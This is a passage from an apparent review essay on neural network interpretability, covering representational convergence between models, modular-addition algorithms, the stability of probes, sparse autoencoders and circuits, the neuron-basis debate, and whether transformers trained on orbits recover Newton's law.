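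Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, provide scores that help to put 0.16 in context, all with 1,024 items and *k* = 10:

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.01 |
| Vision and language model, Wikipedia captions | 0.14 |
| Vision and language model, cleaner or more detailed captions | Just above 0.3 |
| Two language models, Wikipedia captions | About 0.5 |
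| Two vision models, Wikipedia pictures | Up to 0.54 |

The language models' representations have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions, but about 100 directions in them were enough to produce most of the agreement with vision models.

The two groups differ on whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer follow this trend when ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. They used the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy. With long captions written by people, Herbst and colleagues found a correlation of 0.66 between agreement and scores on a general-knowledge test, and 0.73 for science questions. They found no significant correlation for school mathematics, which has less to do with what pictures show. Language models also differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene,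 and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that correcting for this changes the ranking of models. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, where it was still well below the agreement between two vision models.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition allows a much closer comparison, because researchers can work out a network's whole algorithm. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed adds angles, like someone moving the hand of a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes similar networks that appear to use a different algorithm.

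Both kinds of network place the numbers on a circle. The "pizza" algorithm then takes the midpoint between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, or 1 o'clock, the correct answer to 10 + 3. The clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, but the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values.

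The pizza algorithm fails when two inputs are opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. A pizza network should therefore be less confident the further apart its inputs are. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention they had fixed to be uniform. For each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The network got only 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle, but it got every sum right with all its circles, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

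Networks with standard attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, though wider networks needed stronger attention before they mostly learned it. Many networks used neither algorithm. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only about a third arranged the numbers in circles, and the others used lines or more complicated curves.

Later work disputes this contrast. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the trained clock and pizza networks and looked at all the neurons with the same frequency together, instead of one at a time. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape that the pizza algorithm predicts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that clock and pizza networks follow the same procedure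 at a more abstract level, despite their low-level differences.

Even so, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a network forms a different shape when it receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. This shape is a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions, and the disc is a projection of it that merges some of its points. These networks share a family of representations, but an interpretation of one network would still be wrong in some details if applied to another.

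### Small changes and hidden differences

Networks with the same architecture can also reach different solutions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) trained identical copies of a network in the same way, except for a tiny change to one copy's weights. Early in training, changing even a single weight made the copies diverge. Later changes had much less effect. One sign of divergence was that the loss rose and then fell along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. Reordering the neurons can create this barrier without changing the function, so they also measured it after matching the neurons of the two copies. The results show that a tiny early change can alter which solution training finds, but different weights do not prove that the representations differ in any important way.

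Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks found by an open-ended evolutionary search with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Each network draws one picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates, so each hidden unit can also be displayed as a picture. The evolved networks were well organised, with units that matched meaningful parts of the picture. In the trained networks, a single concept was split into unconnected pieces ("fractured"), and changes that should have been independent affected each other ("entangled"). Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks can behave alike but differ internally.

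The experiment is weak evidence about large models, though. Its networks are tiny, and each draws only one picture, which it can do without representing anything that other pictures share. The experiment also compares two ways of producing a network, so it doesn't show whether separate runs of gradient descent would learn the same representation.

Differences between networks that an ordinary test misses can matter when the data change. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) used the term underspecification for cases where the training data and method don't determine which of several equally accurate networks will result. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of corrupted photographs. The seed had therefore affected how the classifiers worked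 in a way that the ordinary test did not detect.

### Whether scale brings networks closer together

The best evidence concerns model size. Within families of models with the same design and mostly the same data, You et al. found that larger models generally agree more with models of the other kind, even after calibration. But larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so this doesn't isolate the effect of width. In networks trained on modular addition, extra width changed which algorithm they were likely to learn.

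Huh and colleagues cite earlier reports by Kornblith and colleagues (2019) and by Roeder and colleagues that agreement increases with both model size and the amount of data, but results that rely on CKA need the correction for width. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' face generators also agreed more as the data grew, but in their outputs rather than their representations.

The claim that training on varied tasks makes representations more alike rests mostly on a theoretical argument. Huh and colleagues reason that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so training on more tasks should leave less room for differences. The 78 vision models they compared fit this prediction, but the models differed in architecture, objective and data at once. Dozens were small networks, many trained on artificial images. Training on real photographs might explain both why some models solved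 more tasks and why those models had similar representations.

### Why agreement does not establish truth

Networks that agree do not provide independent evidence about the world, because they learn from overlapping parts of the internet. Koepke and colleagues would expect this overlap to produce the broad agreement found between images and text. Huh and colleagues add that researchers favour systems that resemble human thinking and designs that suit the available hardware, which may push models towards the same representation for reasons unrelated to the world.

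Even if the theory held exactly, the networks would converge on a representation of how often things occur together in the data. In the earlier example of landmines photographed only in dry grass, they would all represent mines and dry grass as highly similar.

This difficulty is a case of what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal value is high for mines and for some patches of dry grass. It might represent mines, with some errors, or it might correctly represent "mine or dry grass". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance, such as those used to support the Platonic hypothesis, can't be used to tell which reading is right. Finding the same value in a second network doesn't help, because the same two readings apply there. The paper suggests looking instead at what a system uses its representations to do.

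*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the inference that they are converging on reality. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of convergence in terms of a probability distribution over events in the world. The paper objects that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. They could converge to some representation of the distribution, but their similarity alone would not show that this representation was accurate.

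## How much data an interpretation needs

Researchers cannot test a network on every possible input, so they infer how it works from a sample of its activity. Their interpretation is therefore an estimate with its own generalisation gap, and may describe the network well on the inputs they studied but badly on others.

Suppose someone writes a description of a network and then counts how often it mispredicts the network's output on 200 fresh prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the description's true error rate is at most 9 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. If they instead test 1,000 candidate descriptions on those prompts and keep the best, the margin grows to 16 points, just as generalisation bounds grow with the number of functions to choose from. Getting back to 9 points would take about 660 prompts.

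Larger samples reduce this kind of error, but they don't help if two descriptions fit every possible input equally well. That problem comes up with all three main methods.

### Probes

A probe is trained on representations labelled with a property, such as each word's part of speech. A linear probe has one weight for each value in the representation, plus a threshold. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations.

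High accuracy on the examples used to train a probe is weak evidence that the probe has found a property in the network. A linear probe that reads 4,096 values can almost always fit any two-way labelling of 1,000 examples, including a random one. With about 8,200 examples, it can still fit half of all possible labellings. Accuracy on held-out examples is better evidence, but the probe may have learned to compute the property instead of reading it from the network.

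Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave every distinct word a random label, so that "cat" might always be type 7 and "run" type 2. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly better than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were considerably more selective. The first-layer probes may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to recognise in that layer.

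The amount of labelled data matters in a similar way. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does* (2018), Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman compared trained networks with an untrained one that had random weights. Probes did strikingly well on the untrained network when they had plenty of labels, but not when labels were scarce. An untrained network's activations still carry information about which word it was given, and with enough labels a probe can learn each word's usual part of speech. More labels therefore improve the probe but can make its success weaker evidence about what the network learned.

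Checking whether the network uses what a selective probe finds requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. It then measured how much the model's word predictions suffered, and compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much the model depended on that property.

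### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its training data are millions or billions of representations, one per token, and it rewrites each as

**a** ≈ *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₚ**d**ₚ.

The directions **d** form the learned dictionary, and nearly all the strengths *z* are zero for any one token. An encoder computes the strengths, and a decoder holds the directions. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is active. They turned to this method because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

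Different dictionaries can reconstruct the same representations about equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired the features one to one to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the features were shared, even though this threshold allows the two directions to be about 45° apart. In a larger pair trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared.

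Adding more runs increased the share of matched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. A single run therefore misses features that a reader would find meaningful. The overlap between runs fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It was also higher for an older design with ReLU units. Earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% agreement for that design, though with smaller dictionaries.

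Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how these results depend on the amount of data. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was nearly as good with the smallest sample. In one ReLU autoencoder, the score for preserving the language model's predictions was 0.993 with 5 million tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. The features themselves took far more data to settle, as these results for the language model Gemma-2-2B show:

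| Autoencoder | Tokens | Same partner by encoder and decoder | Also similar enough to count as shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Having the same partner is a weak criterion, since one feature for medical words had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index in both autoencoders, which is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. If they did, the table leaves out the variation between seeds, and independent runs would probably agree even less.

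Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of unlimited data, the full and the reduced sample must lead to the same features if four conditions hold. Both runs must have the same objective, the average loss on each sample must approach the true average, training must find the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the features. Collecting more data directly ensures only that the average loss approaches the true average. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the loss, where training can stop before it reaches the best solution.

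The choice of tokens also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues chose tokens that differed as much as possible, automatic descriptions of the features scored higher in 79% of comparisons with random samples of the same size. But the reconstruction was worse, because this selection favours unusually large activations. A high interpretability score may therefore come from a sample that misrepresents the network's ordinary activity.

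Ghosh and colleagues cite a good reply to the seed results. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable features carry little of the information needed for reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that do reappear from run to run. Two runs may therefore find the same plane but different axes within it, much as equal predictions fix a last layer only up to a linear map. This defends claims about subspaces, but not a claim that one particular feature is a unit of the model's computation.

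A more basic worry is that the text alone could produce readable features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained transformers. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a feature for one word can appear even if the network has learned nothing. Readable features are evidence about training only if they are more readable, or more abstract, than features from a random network.

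### Circuit discovery

Circuit discovery looks for the few components and connections that produce a given behaviour. It uses pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant respect, such as "The key" and "The keys" for subject–verb agreement. Researchers score a connection by running the network on the first prompt, giving that connection the value it would have on the second, and measuring how much the output changes. They average each connection's score over many pairs, keep the connections with the largest effects, and call the result a circuit.

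Computing exact scores for 30,000 connections on 1,000 pairs takes about 60 million runs of the network. Most researchers instead estimate each effect by multiplying the change in the connection's value by the gradient of the output. The estimate is accurate only if the network responds roughly linearly to the change.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit that a search finds as a statistic and ask how much it varies. For three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, they drew 100 new data sets from the original one by sampling with replacement, and used each to search for a circuit. They compared circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33.

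They found instability at every stage. Even exact scores varied widely between prompts from the same source. The gradient estimates added error, and the cut-off then turned small differences in score into different circuits. Rewording the prompts or changing the settings also changed the circuit. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their data and report how stable the circuit is.

Part of this variation is sampling error that a better estimator can reduce. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that gives more consistent circuits from one batch of prompts to the next. It also finds that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits, so adding more prompts of one form would help researchers estimate the circuit for that form but not the circuits for others. According to the paper, a third kind of variation, in how well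 one circuit accounts for individual prompts, is largely harmless because the worst scores often come from how researchers define the measure.

Even a stable circuit may be one of several that reproduce a network's behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively, trained on logical functions such as "exactly one of two inputs is 1". They found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour of the same network, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways.

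It is easy to build such a network by hand. For inputs *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, let it add the results of two routes and answer "yes" if the sum is above 0.5:

- Route A: max(*x* + *y*, 0) − 2 max(*x* + *y* − 1, 0)
- Route B: max(*x* − *y*, 0) + max(*y* − *x*, 0)

Route A counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. Route B looks for a difference between the inputs. Either route alone gives the right answer for all four inputs, so each passes the sufficiency test, which keeps the route and removes everything else. There are no other inputs on which the two could be compared. Removing either route alone changes no answers, so neither is necessary. The faithful description is that the network has two redundant routes, and discovering this requires testing both sufficiency and necessity.

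An interpretation can also be accurate only for familiar inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on sequences of brackets that must close in the right order. They then simplified the networks' internal values, for example by keeping only the main directions of variation. The simplified networks matched the originals better on familiar kinds of sequences than on unfamiliar ones, such as those with deeper nesting. This is probably because the internal values for shallow sequences barely vary along a direction needed only for deep nesting, so the simplification discards that direction.

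### Reading the neurons directly

If learned dictionaries are unstable, researchers could do without them. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the early evidence for polysemantic neurons and that they can interpret most neurons as they are. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of that evidence.

The most famous case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The new interpretation is that it detects a V shape. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, adds that flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round objects reduce its activation. These extra cases matter because someone who looks long enough can find something in common between almost any two images.

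Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with a modernised architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the new version 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. According to Leiphone, neurons remained interpretable even when ten of them replaced a layer of 480.

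The essay reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations. About 90% of these sets of activations had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project led by Cammarata had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. The essay argues that many apparent mixtures of jobs grow step by step during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

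A follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions on text. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. From the description alone, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. When a neuron was switched off, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73% of the restorable damage. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

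The last result is the most persuasive because it tests predictions about text that had not yet been written. However, a description with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags. If a neuron is active in 1% of 10,000 passages, and the description is wrong about 5% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones, it would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495. Random text is also an easy comparison, and passages on closely related subjects would be a harder test.

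Reading neurons directly has a statistical advantage because it doesn't require training a second network, whose random seed would affect the list of units. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features of transcoders, which imitate a layer using sparse features, closely match single neurons. The remaining features varied between seeds, but some represented interpretable concepts that the neurons lacked.

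Other work supports part of Cammarata's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activated on two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, and contributed the name "John" in both. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons were generally related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than searching for keywords but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

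*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested whether groups of neurons were both necessary and sufficient for a model's predictions. In one case, six neurons, together with four that are always active, largely preserved the predictions after everything else in the MLP blocks (the fully connected parts) of the same layers was removed. Many prompts had no such group.

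The objections concern how widely these findings apply. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, and anyone tracing one prediction has to deal with that number rather than the share. Goodfire's test also left out a sub-network that processes every token. Including it raised the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%.

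Some neurons still respond to several subjects. *DUNE* (2026) describes one in Gemma 3 270M that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The neuron's automatic description scored 0.93, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron responds to only one subject. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) agrees that the neurons probably don't store features in overlapping form, but expects overlap in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. That overlap would keep the total from being easy to interpret even if each neuron responded to only one subject.

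The essay's reception was mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since one can describe most of a model's neurons without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. For a handful of models, there is now good evidence that many individual neurons have a short, predictive description.

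### From one model to others

A claim about how language models work in general needs to be tested on a sample of models. Ten thousand prompts given to a single network still provide a sample of only one model. Even changing the random seed can alter how many attention heads carry an answer, as He and colleagues found.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) points out that "the same mechanism" can mean several things. Components in two models may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. A finding about one model can carry over to another in some of these respects but not others.

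Trott tested two of them on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. Such heads appeared in all four sizes after about 1,000 steps, or two billion tokens, and a single curve over training time accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier and more strongly. The heads' locations in the network varied much more, both between seeds and between sizes.

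This is a favourable case, since attending to the previous token is simple and useful, and the models come from one family with the same training data. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do with the information. With only nine seeds, even if all nine show some property, the share of all seeds that have it could be as low as 72%, at 95% confidence.

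### What to hold out

The right test depends on what an interpretation claims:

| Claim | Data to hold out | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A representation contains a property | New sentences with new words | Random labels, and an untrained network |
| A dictionary lists a model's features | A second run with another seed | The same method on random weights |
| A circuit produces a behaviour | New prompts and new wordings | Random circuits of the same size |
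| A neuron has a certain job | Kinds of text not used for the description | Closely related text that should not activate it |
| Models of a certain type share a mechanism | Other seeds, sizes and families | The variation between seeds |

For the first four, an intervention adds evidence that observation can't, provided that the researchers write down the expected effect before they run it.

New text from the same source is the easiest to hold out, but it leaves the most untested. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts Goodfire's results rest on and lists others worth trying, including gibberish, malicious prompts, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. The post also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than one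 could by just reading the prompt.

Ruling out rare failures takes the most data. If a description makes no mistakes on 300 held-out prompts, its error rate on prompts of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 prompts without a mistake. Searching for inputs that break the description can find a counterexample with far fewer prompts. Tigges and colleagues' models similarly searched for text that strongly activates a neuron. But a search that finds no counterexample provides no such limit on the error rate, because its inputs are not a random sample.

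## Whether a network that predicts a system has found its laws

Planetary motion is a good test of what accurate prediction shows about a network, because physicists already know the laws behind it. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse around the Sun, which is enough to predict its path. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between two bodies of masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*:

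*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *G* is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling objects and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. A network could predict orbits well in either way.

### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The network read the bodies' positions at regular intervals and predicted the next ones. The researchers rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, each with its own token. In new solar systems, the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Even 100 steps ahead, the squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had not moved.

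They then tested the network's inductive bias by giving it new tasks with little data. In Newton's mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, together called the state, determine what happens next. They built 100 small data sets whose targets were weighted sums of these quantities, and fine-tuned a copy of the network on each. If the network relied on the state, it should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states, but often it didn't. It also often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

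In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 9,000 systems, then applied symbolic regression to its predictions for others. Symbolic regression searches through combinations of variables and operations for a formula that is accurate and short. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple nearest-neighbour method that used the true state of each system, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

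These results support the conclusion that no single short law describes the fine-tuned network's predictions. They do not show that the network contains five laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple rule, that formula will depend on the sample.

The orbits also contain almost no information about a planet's own mass. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but so is the force needed to accelerate it, and the mass cancels out. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by revealing two true forces from each test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and symbolic regression then gave *m*₁/e^*r*, which is still wrong.

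Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and the move each network rated most likely was legal more than 99% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. Predicting the next move may only require distinguishing boards with different legal moves. Still, learning to predict moves helped a transformer later judge which colour had more pieces. Its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

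### How the context changes what the network learns

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure partly to the tokens. The 7,000 tokens start with unrelated random representations, so the network has to learn which values are close together. In Vafa and colleagues' trained network, a linear probe on the token representations recovered only 86% of the variation in the coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. In a simpler task with one coordinate, the fitted formula implies that doubling the number of tokens requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

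Using the coordinates directly avoids this problem but lets small errors grow, because each prediction becomes part of the next input. These errors can eventually send the planet into the star. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors.

They then varied how many past positions the network could see, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape and direction of the ellipse. The table gives the approximate share of the variation that the best probe recovered.

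| Positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

The network represented the orbit much as Kepler described it when its context was long. When its context held only two positions, which are enough to work out the planet's location and velocity, it represented the force almost perfectly.

The task itself partly explains the second result. For short time steps, the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one is proportional to the acceleration. A network that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore compute something close to the force. The experiment was also simpler than Vafa and colleagues' because every planet orbited the same star and the time step never changed. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian network would use the force in new tasks.

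The networks with a long context also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out noise. Choosing the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have favoured Kepler's description over Newton's.

### Reading the force without retraining the network

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning can destroy the structure researchers are looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment, but instead of retraining the network, they froze it and trained a linear probe to predict the force. They tested several methods on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training conditions:

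| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning the whole network changed its deeper layers most and weakened their information about speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits Vafa and colleagues' test on our solar system, which has only one star, but doesn't obviously fit their larger experiment, where the stars' masses varied tenfold and the formulas were still wrong.

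Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In simulations of exploding stars, Internò and colleagues' networks predicted poorly, and linear probes recovered almost no information about the energy of the gas. Fine-tuning a whole network to predict that energy still gave a correlation of 0.71, presumably because the fine-tuning itself taught the network about the energy.

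The frozen orbit network did not contain the full law either. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave 1/*r*² plus an extra term that depended on the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/*r*² by the masses. The probe's predictions were off by about 25% on average.

The two findings are compatible. A linear probe shows that information about the force is present, and the fine-tuning test shows that the network does not readily build on that information when it learns something new. A scientist who hopes to apply a network to new problems needs it both to contain the information and to build on it readily.

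Networks trained on other physical systems also vary in how they represent the physics. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes transformers that were trained on oscillators and internally compute the matrix exponential, a standard method for solving such systems. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that networks trained on video spread information about motion over many dimensions instead of storing it in a few readable variables.

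### Laws extracted from graph networks

Researchers have recovered Newton's law from networks whose structure already resembles mechanics. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) used graph networks, which represent each body as a node and compute a message between every pair. Each message corresponds to a force, and summing the messages corresponds to summing the forces. Researchers can then use symbolic regression to search for a formula that fits the message function alone. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) reported that searching for a formula directly in the raw data was intractable for the problems it studied.

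Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to real data. They trained a graph network to predict the acceleration of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) from 30 years of their positions. They then used symbolic regression to test over 100 million formulas on the learned force function. The formula with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law of gravitation.

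The network also estimated the masses, with an average error of 9.1%. When the researchers replaced the learned force function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The estimates were worst for bodies such as Venus and the smallest moons, whose masses hardly affect the motion of the others and so are hard to infer from the data. The formula also predicted the orbits over the next three years more accurately than the network it came from.

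Lemos and colleagues supplied much of the theory beforehand:

- Forces act between pairs of bodies, and the forces on a body add up.
- The forces within a pair are equal and opposite (Newton's third law).
- A body's acceleration is the total force divided by a fixed number for that body (Newton's second law).
- Only relative positions matter, and turning the whole system changes nothing. They built in the first of these and taught the second by rotating the training data at random.
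- Distances enter the network on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easier to learn forces of very different sizes.
- The formula uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and shorter formulas are better.

The method had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two fixed numbers, along with the values of those numbers and of *G*. Vafa and colleagues' transformer had none of this structure and had to learn even which tokens described the same planet. The comparison shows how much the right assumptions help, but it doesn't show that graph networks would find the laws of a system whose basic mechanics nobody understood. These assumptions, like those needed for structural identifiability, rule out most of the other ways to fit the data.

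The method has also produced a previously unknown formula, described in the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025). The formula came from a detailed simulation of dark matter, and it predicts how concentrated the dark matter is from the masses of nearby structures. Because there is no known law to compare it with, researchers have to test such a formula on new data before they can trust it.

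### Whether opacity prevents understanding

If nobody can read a law out of a network, can scientists still use the network to understand the system it predicts? Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Scientists often understand something through a model without knowing how every part of it works. A climate modeller who needs factorials does not have to know which procedure the computer uses to calculate them.
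2. Hidden details do no harm if they leave the overall result unchanged. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, people move house when fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own group. Neighbourhoods become segregated whether one runs the model on a computer or with coins on a checkerboard.
3. What Schelling's model lacked at first was evidence that such preferences really make people move. Without it, the model showed how segregation could arise, but not how it does.
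4. Neural networks are in a similar position. Researchers know how they trained and tested a network and roughly which features it uses. The main obstacle is therefore "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

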